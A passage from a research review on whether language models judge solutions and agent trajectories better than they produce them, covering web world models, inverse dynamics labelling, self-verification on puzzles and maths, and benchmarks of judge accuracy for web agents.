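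Seeing the real outcomes of actions has helped models less on whole tasks. Chae and colleagues compare their work with a tree-search agent by Koh and colleagues, which tries several actions on the website, looks at the resulting pages, and returns to the most promising one. With GPT-4o and at most five actions, search raised the success rate on WebArena from 15.0% to 19.2%. By comparison, if a task took five independent choices, raising accuracy on each from 53% to 73% would raise the success rate from 4% to 21%.

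One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the ten options in the second test always included a right one. A real agent has to generate its own candidates, and information about their outcomes doesn't help if all of them are bad.

### Predicted outcomes

Trying out actions is slow, and on a real website it may place an order that the user can't cancel. Researchers have therefore built world models, which predict what an action will lead to. World models also help test the mechanism, because researchers can use them to measure how much an agent gains from outcomes that are predicted rather than observed.

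Chae and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 14,000 recorded steps to describe how an action would change a web page. Its predictions raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 12.8% to 16.6%, nearly as large a gain as tree search achieved with real outcomes. But the predictions covered only 43% of the statements in a description of the real change, compared with 34% for GPT-4o's own predictions. In a sample of 50 wrong predictions, 42% included things that weren't on the real page, such as products that the shop didn't sell.

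On a smaller set of 200 tasks, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 18.0% when a scoring model rated actions without any predicted outcome, 17.5% with predictions from an untrained GPT-4o-mini, and 22.0% with predictions from the trained model. This fits the idea that the agent lacked knowledge of how the websites behave and that training supplied it, although the increase from 18.0% to 22.0% is only eight tasks.

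Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, got a different result with a stronger model. In their method, WebDreamer, GPT-4o proposes several actions, describes what each would change, scores the imagined results and carries out the action with the highest score. WebDreamer succeeded on 23.6% of tasks in VisualWebArena, where tasks involve images, compared with 17.6% for an agent that acts directly. On 100 tasks on real websites, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gain was much smaller when GPT-4o scored the proposed actions without imagining their results.

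GPT-4o wrote the predictions itself, so these gains must come from information about outcomes that it already had but didn't use when it acted directly. Part of the difficulty of acting therefore seems to be a failure to predict outcomes first, and better prompting can reduce it. A newer model that reasons at length before each action may already make such predictions, in which case WebDreamer would help it less.

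When WebDreamer simulated two or three steps ahead, it still did better than the agent that acted directly, but by less than when it simulated only one. GPT-4o tended to predict a convenient next action even when the predicted page didn't offer one, so every option seemed to lead towards the goal. A judge of a real trajectory doesn't have this problem, because the trajectory already shows which actions were possible on the website.

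### Whether newer models predict better

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) revisits the first of Chae and colleagues' tests with better wrong options. The researchers searched recorded WebArena attempts for pages where different attempts had taken different actions. This gave them 7,730 decision points where they knew the real outcome of at least two actions.

The world model reads the page and one of the actions, and describes what will happen. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, then reads only the description and two real pages, one that followed this action and one that followed another action from the same starting page. The prediction counts as correct if Qwen3-32B matches it to the right page. This tests whether the world model can foresee how the outcomes of two actions differ, which an agent needs to know to choose between them.

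| World model | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.9% |
| WebWorld-8B, trained to write out the next page | 70.2% |
| WebDreamer-7B, trained to describe the change | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to write out the next page | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the matching task | 80.8% |

WebDreamer-7B is a small world model that Gu and colleagues trained on 3.1 million web interactions. The models in the last two rows were trained on the same data. Training Qwen3-8B to reproduce the whole page made its predictions useless for matching, probably because most of a page stays the same after a click and the important change gets lost. Rewarding Qwen3-8B for descriptions that Qwen3-32B could match to the right page raised its score by 18 points. Its advantage over WebDreamer-7B shrank but remained when GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B did the matching.

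Specialised world models now predict web outcomes much better than GPT-4o does. Qwen3-8B, a small general model from 2025, is also somewhat better than GPT-4o. The comparison includes none of the leading general models of 2026, so it doesn't show how well they predict. GPT-4o's chance-level score may understate its ability to predict, because the test also depends on what a model includes in its description. A long, accurate description that leaves out the one relevant change would fail.

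The researchers also repeated the second kind of test with predicted outcomes instead of real ones. A model had to prefer the right action to each of four wrong ones, on tasks from four web benchmarks. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones.

| Test | Outcomes | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues: GPT-4o picks one action from ten | Given | 53% | 73% |
| *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*: Qwen2.5-7B prefers the right action to all four others | Predicted | 42.8% | 54.7% |
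| The same, after training Qwen2.5-7B to rank actions | Predicted | 55.8% | 72.7% |
| Koh and colleagues' tree search: GPT-4o completes WebArena tasks | Real | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| Chae and colleagues: GPT-4o completes WebArena tasks | Predicted | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Gu and colleagues: GPT-4o completes VisualWebArena tasks | Predicted | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*: GPT-4o completes WebArena-Lite tasks | Predicted | 21.8% | 28.5% |

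Showing the model the outcomes of actions helped in every row, by 12 to 20 points when it chose a single action from a list and by 4 to 7 points when it had to complete a task. Qwen2.5-7B gained more from the outcomes after it was trained to rank actions than before.

In the last row, the agent without outcomes still proposed five actions and ranked them. A plain agent that proposed only one action completed 13.9% of the tasks. Proposing and ranking actions without outcomes therefore added 7.9 points, slightly more than the 6.7 points that the predicted outcomes added. GPT-4o was better at comparing actions than at naming the best one straight away, even without seeing their outcomes.

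### Inferring an action from what came before and after

Work on learned controllers offers a parallel with much more data. An inverse dynamics model infers an action from what happened before and after it. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used one in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* to learn from online videos of people playing Minecraft. These videos are plentiful, but they don't record which keys the player pressed.

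Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They then compared two models trained on the recordings. Write o_t for the video frame at time t, and a_t for the player's action. An imitation model predicts the action from the frames so far:

P(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

The inverse dynamics model predicts the same action but also sees the frames that follow, up to the last frame T:

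P(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, …, o_T)

The inverse model needed about a hundredth of the data to predict actions equally well. Trained on 1,962 hours of recordings, it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements. Even 100 hours may be enough, because training it on more hardly improved the agents that learned from its labels.

Baker and colleagues used the inverse model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained an agent to imitate the players in it. The agent learned to chop down trees and turn the wood into planks. It also made crafting tables, but only 0.19 per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the people they had paid to play. After further training by reinforcement learning, a version of the agent made a diamond pickaxe, a task that takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, in 2.5% of its attempts.

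This comparison is better controlled than most, because both models learn from the same recordings and give the same kind of answer. It shows that seeing what happened next makes an action easier to identify. But it overstates how much harder it is to act well than to identify an action. A player who comes to a fork may go left or right, so even a perfect imitator can't always predict the next key press from what came before. An agent with a goal doesn't need to predict the player's choice, since either path may reach the goal. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the variety of human behavior, which is far more complex than the rules of the game.

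### Labels for computer use

In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents that use a computer through screenshots. They trained a small inverse model on about 600,000 steps that an automated browser had recorded on live websites. Given the screens before and after an action, the model identified the action correctly 91.7% of the time, including details such as where the user clicked or what they typed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without this training, scored 70.5%.

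Comparing this 70.5% with the 19.0% of OSWorld tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completes as an agent doesn't show that labelling an action is easier than choosing one. The 70.5% is for single steps, and an agent can take up to 50 steps to complete a task, over which errors can compound.

The training results are more informative. Song and colleagues labelled the same 53,125 tutorial videos twice, once with their inverse model and once by prompting UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent that other researchers trained for computer use. They then trained agents on each set of labels. WindowsAgentArena is a benchmark of Windows tasks.

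| Source of labels (accuracy in a separate test) | UI-TARS on OSWorld | UI-TARS on WindowsAgentArena | Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on videos | 27.3% | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| UI-TARS (72.3%) | 23.8% | 12.9% | 5.4% |
| Inverse model (91.7%) | 31.1% | 24.0% | 13.0% |

UI-TARS became a worse agent when it trained on its own labels. It could see the result of each action, and the people in the videos presumably knew what they were doing, but its labels still contained too many errors. Seeing the results made the task easier for a model trained to use them, but UI-TARS had no such training.

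The 91.7% is probably too high for the videos. It was measured on the same kind of automated web browsing as the training data, whereas the videos show people using desktop programs. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, checked a similar system on real tutorials, and reviewers found that it had identified only 65.8% of 500 actions correctly. Their system also has to detect when each action happened. On recordings with known actions, 88% of its detections were right, and it found 70% of the actions overall but only 8% of single key presses, which often change little on the screen. Training on the system's labels before the usual human demonstrations still raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld from 9.3% to 15.8%.

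Some actions become visible only much later. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* gives the example of copying text, which a model can't label until it sees the text pasted somewhere. The company trained an inverse model on 40,000 hours of labelled recordings and used it to label a collection of 11 million hours. Agents that learned from these labels did better at mouse tasks than agents that learned from human recordings, but they improved more slowly at typing, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, says such errors are most common in unusual situations, where correct labels matter most.

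### Actions and goals

A model can identify an action without knowing what it was for. If a screen shows a tea and the next one shows it on a wish list, the user almost certainly clicked "Add to Wish List". But the model can't tell from the click why the user wanted the tea there, or whether the user's task is now complete.

Systems that learn from videos therefore get the goal from somewhere else. When Song and colleagues look for a video to help with a task, they use its title as the description of what it shows. Lu and colleagues have GPT-5 write the purpose of each action from the screens before and after it and the narration in the surrounding minutes. Their 65.8% figure covers the actions, not these explanations. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) first labels the actions, then has a model write an objective for each sequence.

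The judge of an agent's trajectory already has a record of every action, so it doesn't need to infer actions, the skill that inverse dynamics models learn so quickly. Video PreTraining is therefore good evidence that hindsight makes one kind of judgement easier to learn, but it doesn't show how well a model can judge whether an agent reached its goal.

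## Tests in which the same model solves and checks

Plans, puzzles and mathematics problems have exact answers, so a short program can score a model both on solving a problem and on judging a proposed solution. This makes the comparison cleaner than in ALFWorld, where acting scores depended heavily on the set-up. But these tests have no environment, so the checker reads a solution without seeing what it led to.

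### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues, who doubted that complexity theory applies to language models, tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem.

- **Game of 24:** combine four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph coloring:** color the points of a network, using a limited number of colors, so that no two connected points match.
- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that puts blocks into given stacks.
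- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same planning problem with misleading names, so that one of the actions is now "succumb".

Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose a solution, then judge and criticise it in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 accepted the solution, that was its final answer. If not, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they replaced GPT-4 as the critic with a program that makes no mistakes. They also tested GPT-4 without feedback, sending it the original prompt until the program accepted an answer, up to 15 times.

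| Problems solved out of 100 | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program as critic | Program, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36–38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 34–38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60–87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 6–10 | 9 |

Self-criticism improved GPT-4's results in Blocksworld but worsened them on the other tasks, most clearly in graph coloring. The checking program helped on every task, largely because it gave GPT-4 more attempts and never accepted a wrong answer. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback makes little difference, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 solved 60 problems when the program reported only that a plan was wrong and 87 when it identified the first mistake.

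They also measured GPT-4's verdicts on 500 proposed solutions for each task except Game of 24, which had 4,100. The last column shows the score of a checker that rejects every solution.

| | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy of verdicts | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Graph coloring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 72.4% | 76.4% |
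| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 82.4% | 69.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

(The Blocksworld accuracy follows from the error counts. Stechly and colleagues give 71.8%, which doesn't match those counts.)

In graph coloring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the correct solutions and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts were useless for filtering. A checker has to clear every connection to accept a coloring, but needs only one conflict to reject it. GPT-4's criticisms often cited connections that didn't exist, and one such error is enough to reject a correct coloring. Errors compound in this way when a judge must confirm that every part of a solution is correct.

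The ordinary version of Blocksworld and the version with misleading names are logically identical, and a program checks plans in both equally fast. Yet GPT-4 accepted 84.5% of correct plans in the ordinary version and 2.9% in the other. GPT-4's familiarity with the problem evidently mattered more than how much computation the check requires.

However, the self-criticism results are a poor measure of the generation–verification gap. If the error rates in the table held for GPT-4's own attempts, keeping only the accepted ones would raise its success rate from 40% to about 75% in Blocksworld, and from 5% to about 29% in Game of 24. These estimates are probably too high, because they treat all problems as equally hard, and no filter helps with a puzzle that GPT-4 never solves. But they suggest that GPT-4's verdicts on Game of 24 were informative even though self-criticism didn't help. Unlike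 filtering, self-criticism put GPT-4's own faulty criticism in the prompt after each rejection, which may have led its next attempt further astray.

### Following a plan without seeing its effects

A model that checks a written plan has to work out each action's effects from the rules. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark of planning skills, has separate tests for writing plans, checking them and predicting their effects. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 problems and judged 58.6% of plans correctly. Checking scored 24 points higher even though a lucky "no" was not enough to get credit for rejecting a plan. GPT-4 also had to name either the first impossible action and an unmet condition for it, or a goal that the plan missed.

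GPT-4 did worse when it had to describe the state that would result from a series of possible actions, getting 31.8% correct. A verdict can be right without a complete picture of the final state, because only the goal and the conditions for each action matter. The judge of an agent's trajectory can read much of the state from the observations, so it may do better than a plan checker of equal skill. But a judge of a web agent lacks the complete starting state and the full set of rules, both of which are in the PlanBench prompt.

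GPT-4's planning scores are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several generations of models on 360 much harder problems from eight planning domains. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
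| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when random strings replaced the names, so the weakness that Mystery Blocksworld exposed in GPT-4 has largely disappeared from the strongest of these models, at least for writing plans.

Some of the new plans run to hundreds of steps. Writing one takes much the same bookkeeping as checking one, since the model has to track the blocks without observing them. But a planner can choose a plan that is easy to follow, while a checker has to follow whatever plan it receives, however convoluted. The written reasoning of the Gemini models shows that they often put every block on the table and then built the stacks, the shortcut that makes Bylander's version of the problem easy.

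Models have become better at checking too. *ACPBench* (2024) tests planning with yes-or-no questions. Many models with seven or eight billion parameters scored close to 50% on whether a plan was valid, about what guessing would give. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) made the questions open-ended, so that a model must give the position of the first invalid step. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models on this version, and Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B both found the faulty step in 93.1% of cases.

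These scores can't replace the old comparison for GPT-4, because Corrêa and colleagues checked the plans with a program rather than with the models, and Huang and colleagues didn't have their models write whole plans. GPT-4's 24-point advantage in checking may since have grown, shrunk or reversed.

### Recognising an answer

Huang and colleagues compared producing an answer with recognising one by asking some of the ACPBench Hard questions in three formats: open-ended, multiple choice with four options, and yes-or-no about one proposed answer. The table gives averages over the models they tested.

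| Question | Open | Four options | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the first invalid step of a plan | 45.5% | 49.2% | 71.3% |
| Describe what an action changes | 46.0% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| List every action that is possible now | 15.5% | 78.8% | 81.7% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 2.9% | 65.6% | 62.5% |

Guessing alone would score 25% with four options and 50% on yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't account for the whole difference. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the scores in the last row imply that it knows the answer to 54% of the questions with four options and 25% of the yes-or-no questions, compared with at most 3% of the open ones. Recognition is easier even after this rough correction, and picking the best of four options is easier than judging one answer alone.

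Answer options barely helped models find the first invalid step, probably because that task already involves checking. They helped most where a model would otherwise have to search through many possibilities. Proposed answers could therefore help a judge much more when the hard part of a task is finding something, such as one product among thousands, than when it is following what happened.

Another of their experiments, relevant to partial observation, asked which facts could become true after some sequence of actions. Qwen3.5-27B answered 55.4% of these questions correctly without help and 70.0% when the prompt listed every fact that could become true. When the prompt listed only about half of these facts, accuracy fell to 36.9%, presumably because the model treated the missing ones as impossible. An incomplete record can be worse than none if the model treats it as complete. A model judging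 a trajectory runs the same risk when it reads about the places an agent looked and doesn't account for the rest.

A model may also be able to judge more accurately than its verdicts show. Huang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. For questions about what an action changes, the probe reached 88%. The probe had an advantage because it learned from correct labels and the models didn't, but the result suggests that some checking errors occur when a model turns its information into a verdict.

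### Mathematics and Sudoku

Song and colleagues defined the gap as a formula in *Mind the Gap* and measured it on models that had received only pretraining. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and scored each of its own answers. The paper then compared the accuracy of the high-scoring answers with that of all 128.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, almost no method of checking helped the smallest models, even though they could solve some of the problems. For larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining, provided that the models reasoned in writing before scoring an answer from 1 to 10. The absolute gap did not show this trend, probably because larger models make fewer errors that checking could remove.

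The gains were also modest. In a comparison of three ways of checking, Qwen-2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters gained 0.2 to 5.3 points from any single method. Keeping only the answers that passed two or three checks usually helped a little more, and the largest gain was 7.7 points.

The models also could not repeat the gain indefinitely. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers the models had accepted, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers had become less varied, which leaves a filter less to choose from. Song and colleagues also found that in two of the models, part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format, so a rise in accuracy after such training can overstate how well a model judges.

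Sudoku should be a better case for the hypothesis, because checking a finished grid is much simpler than filling one in. Song and colleagues used a 4-by-4 version, in which every row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The table compares the Sudoku results with those for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. For Natural Questions, the table shows the better of two filtering thresholds.

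| Model | Sudoku: solved | Sudoku: gap (points) | Facts: correct | Facts: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.04 | 13.87% | 0.04 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 | 29.09% | 0.79 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 | 41.45% | 0.28 |

A program can check a Sudoku solution by checking its twelve rows, columns and blocks and comparing it with the numbers given at the start. Yet only the largest models, with 70 or 72 billion parameters, gained much from checking their own solutions. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of anyone checking a Sudoku.

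Filtering nearly tripled the 72B model's success rate, from 8.8% to 25.8%, but about three quarters of the answers that passed the filter were still wrong. A large gap therefore shows that a verifier improves on a bad solver, but it doesn't show that the verifier's judgments are reliable.

### Questions of fact

Song and colleagues expected the near-zero gaps on factual questions because they reasoned that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking adds no information. Lu and colleagues likewise found that verification helped less on tasks that depend on factual recall than on mathematics and logic.

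In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) controlled what models learned and reached a more complicated conclusion. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of invented facts, such as the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

The models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge proposed answers well above chance but hardly ever produce the answer itself. With enough training, this gap disappeared in most models. It reappeared when the models later trained on unrelated facts, because they lost the ability to produce the invented facts sooner than the ability to recognise them.

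Davidson and colleagues found a similar sequence in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models could neither produce nor recognise the least documented facts, such as old lottery numbers. They could recognise but not produce some better-documented facts, and could do both for well-documented ones, such as recent stock index prices.

This fits with Song and colleagues' result because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a model always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia but accepts Canberra when someone suggests it. Davidson and colleagues' test would count this as a fact that the model can recognise but not produce. Song and colleagues' test would measure a gap of zero, because it filters the model's own answers and none of them is "Canberra".

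Models can also be worse at checking answers than at giving them. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training data did not indicate that the old answer was now wrong.

### Harder problems and stronger solvers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined what makes a solution hard to judge. They had 15 models judge their own and one another's answers to more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

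Judges' acceptance of correct answers depended mainly on the problem's difficulty. They accepted nearly all correct answers to easy problems but rejected many correct answers to hard ones. How often they caught wrong answers depended mainly on which model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong answers from weak models tended to contain contradictions, whereas those from strong models made an early mistake and then followed consistently from it.

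Suppose both solvers are right half the time and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from either. Filtering would then raise the weaker solver's success rate by 25 points and the stronger one's by 3. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, too, checking helped solvers of low to medium strength most. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o as the judge cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

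As a solver improves, it makes fewer errors, but a judge misses a larger share of those that remain. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use the gap to improve the best agents. A better judge helps on problems of medium difficulty, but on the hardest mathematics problems, the judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65% on an even mix of right and wrong answers, even as they got better at solving problems themselves.

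Zhou and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the answers, so in those cases checking was not a separate, easier skill. On a hard problem, the judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong, which leads it to reject correct answers.

A model that checks an answer by solving the problem again can still show a positive gap. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are split evenly among five alternatives, at 12% each. If it accepts an answer only when the second solution matches, it accepts 40% of its correct answers and 12% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises its success rate from 40% to 69%. But if it always makes the same mistake, it accepts 60% of its wrong answers, and filtering lowers its success rate to 31%.

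A gap in mathematics may therefore come from agreement between attempts rather than an ability to find errors. A judge of agents can rely less on such agreement, because two successful trajectories may share only their outcome.

A model that checks its own solutions is likely to repeat the mistakes it made in them. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers tend to accept solutions resembling their own, and that strong reasoning models gain very little from checking their own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of steps in difficult mathematics solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may be harder to find.

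### Falling short of a perfect checker

Several recent studies compare a model's verdicts with perfect ones. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had GPT-5.4-mini write eight answers to each of 86 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and then pick one of the eight. At least one answer was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right answer on only 41.9%. The "cliff" in the title is this 12.8-percentage-point difference.

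The same figures imply a positive gap. Jain reports that self-selection recovered 36% of the possible gain over a single answer, so a single answer must have been right about 35% of the time. Picking one of eight answers therefore added about 7 points, compared with the 20 that a perfect checker would have added.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, made a similar comparison for training. Each person in their puzzles either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out who is who. With eight people, there are 256 possible answers, but checking one only requires going through the statements. They had Gemma 3 4B judge each of its answers several times, then trained it to prefer the ones it had judged correct.

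| Model and task | One attempt | With its own verdicts | With perfect verdicts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, picking one of eight answers (Jain) | about 35% | 41.9% | 54.7% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after one round of training (Qi and colleagues) | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld with feedback (Stechly and colleagues) | 40% | 55% | 60–87% | 32–75% |

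In every row, the model does worse with its own verdicts than with perfect ones because its own contain errors. This doesn't count against the hypothesis. The gap is the difference between results with imperfect verdicts and results with none, so it can be positive for any verifier that does better than chance. The comparison with perfect verdicts shows how much a better verifier could improve results.

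A model's size and the method used affect how much of that possible improvement it achieves. Training on its own verdicts raised the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 only from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 12-billion-parameter version reached 52.8% when it revised its answers over several rounds of its own feedback, close to the 53.6% achieved by training on perfect verdicts. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) also reports larger gains when Qwen3-4B wrote more answers per question and checked them more thoroughly. The largest gain, 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME, amounts to three problems because the competition has only 30.

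Jain argues that the shortfall widens as models improve, because the stronger of two solvers had the larger shortfall. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the argument fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch. A stronger verifier from another company's family of models raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini's selections by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. On 86 problems, those changes amount to three more right answers and two fewer. A majority vote didn't fix the shortfall either.

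### Checking less accurately than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* challenges the hypothesis more directly. Across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same problems, the opposite of what we would expect if judging were easier. Guessing can't explain the result, because it generally helps a checker more than a solver.

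The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, the opposite of GPT-4's behavior in graph coloring. They also failed to notice small errors in solutions that were otherwise right.

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on which wrong solutions the model has to check. Planting one small error in each correct solution can make checking much harder, while using absurd solutions makes it trivial, and neither changes how hard the problems are to solve. A fairer test of the hypothesis would have each model judge its own attempts, in the proportions it produces them, and would report how many it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects.

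A model can have a positive gap even if it checks less accurately than it solves. In the worked example, verdicts that were 88% accurate still improved the 90% agent. So the claim that models judge better than they solve can be false for a task where their verdicts are still useful.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models were more accurate as checkers when they were given explicit criteria for what counts as correct. Mathematics problems usually make these criteria clear, but instructions to agents often don't. For example, a judge with no rule for whether a mug in a closed fridge counts as cooled can follow every step of a trajectory correctly and still give the wrong verdict.

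## How accurately models judge whether an agent finished its task

To judge an agent's trajectory, unlike a piece of mathematics, a model has to work out what the agent changed in the environment and whether that was what the user wanted. Several studies have measured how often models get this right by comparing the models' verdicts on whole trajectories with labels from people or task-specific programs.

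### Expert labels for web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from web agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks come from five benchmarks, including WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, a set of multi-step office tasks. Six web-agent researchers labelled the attempts as successes or failures. When a second expert relabelled GPT-4o's WebArena attempts, the two labels matched in 89.3% of cases.

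They then tested 12 judges. Nearly all read the instruction, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements). GPT-4o with the accessibility tree had the highest precision, 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it approved had failed. Its recall was 83.1%.

Lù and colleagues conclude that model judges are too imprecise for filtering training data. But precision also depends on how many attempts succeed, and most of these failed. On WorkArena++, experts counted 15% of all attempts as successes, compared with 63% of those that GPT-4o approved. On WebArena, the figures were 38% of all attempts and 70% of approved ones. GPT-4o's verdicts are clearly informative, though some of this gain may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, because the figures pool attempts at different tasks.

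The benchmarks' own checking programs also disagreed with the experts. The programs had higher precision, at 83.8%, but recall of only 55.9%. For example, one WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The program accepts only the park's name, so it rejects a correct answer written as a full sentence. A study that treats such a program's verdicts as the truth will therefore count some of a judge's correct approvals as errors.

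When GPT-4o judged wrongly, the attempt was often right except for one detail. In one case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but GPT-4o wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal. In another, the agent found the travel time the user wanted but then reported the task as impossible, and GPT-4o approved this as well.

The judges also had to flag attempts in which unnecessary actions might have caused side effects. GPT-4o mini's flags were right about 7% of the time. The published rates imply that about 6.5% of all attempts had this problem, so the flags were hardly better than chance.

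### A judge that starts from the requirements

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and WebJudge, a judge that works in three steps. At least two people labelled every attempt by six agents, and a third settled any disagreement.

1. A model lists the requirements in the instruction, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant.
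2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5, and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It reads the instruction, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, then decides between success and failure.

WebJudge agreed with the human labels in 83.6% of cases when running on GPT-4o and 85.7% on o4-mini, a reasoning model. Agreement rose to 87.0% when a small model trained for the purpose selected the screenshots. The table shows the o4-mini results. The last two columns follow from the published agreement and success rates.

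| Agent | Success rate (human labels) | Agreement with WebJudge | Agreement of the best constant verdict | Failures approved | Successes among approved attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 85.3% | 69.3% | 10% | 77% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 86.3% | 72.0% | 9% | 77% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% | 5% | 87% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 87.0% | 71.0% | 6% | 83% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 82.3% | 56.3% | 10% | 91% |
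| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 83.7% | 61.3% | 17% | 89% |

Agreement was lowest for the two best agents, partly because of the base rate. WebJudge improved on a constant verdict by more for these two than for the other agents. However, it approved a larger share of Operator's failures than of any other agent's, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch.

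A later judge of the same design, Qwen3.5-27B in *StructAgent* (2026), did about equally well. It agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 attempts (86%), approving 7 failures and rejecting 14 successes. Judges may not be able to score much higher, since the experts who labelled WebArena attempts agreed with each other only 89% of the time.

Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge on the AgentRewardBench trajectories. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0%, close to that of the checking programs, but its recall was low. Although they don't report recall, it can be calculated for three of the benchmarks from the published precision and success rates.

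| Precision / recall | WebArena | VisualWebArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | 79% / 54% | 85% / 58% | 83% / 38% |
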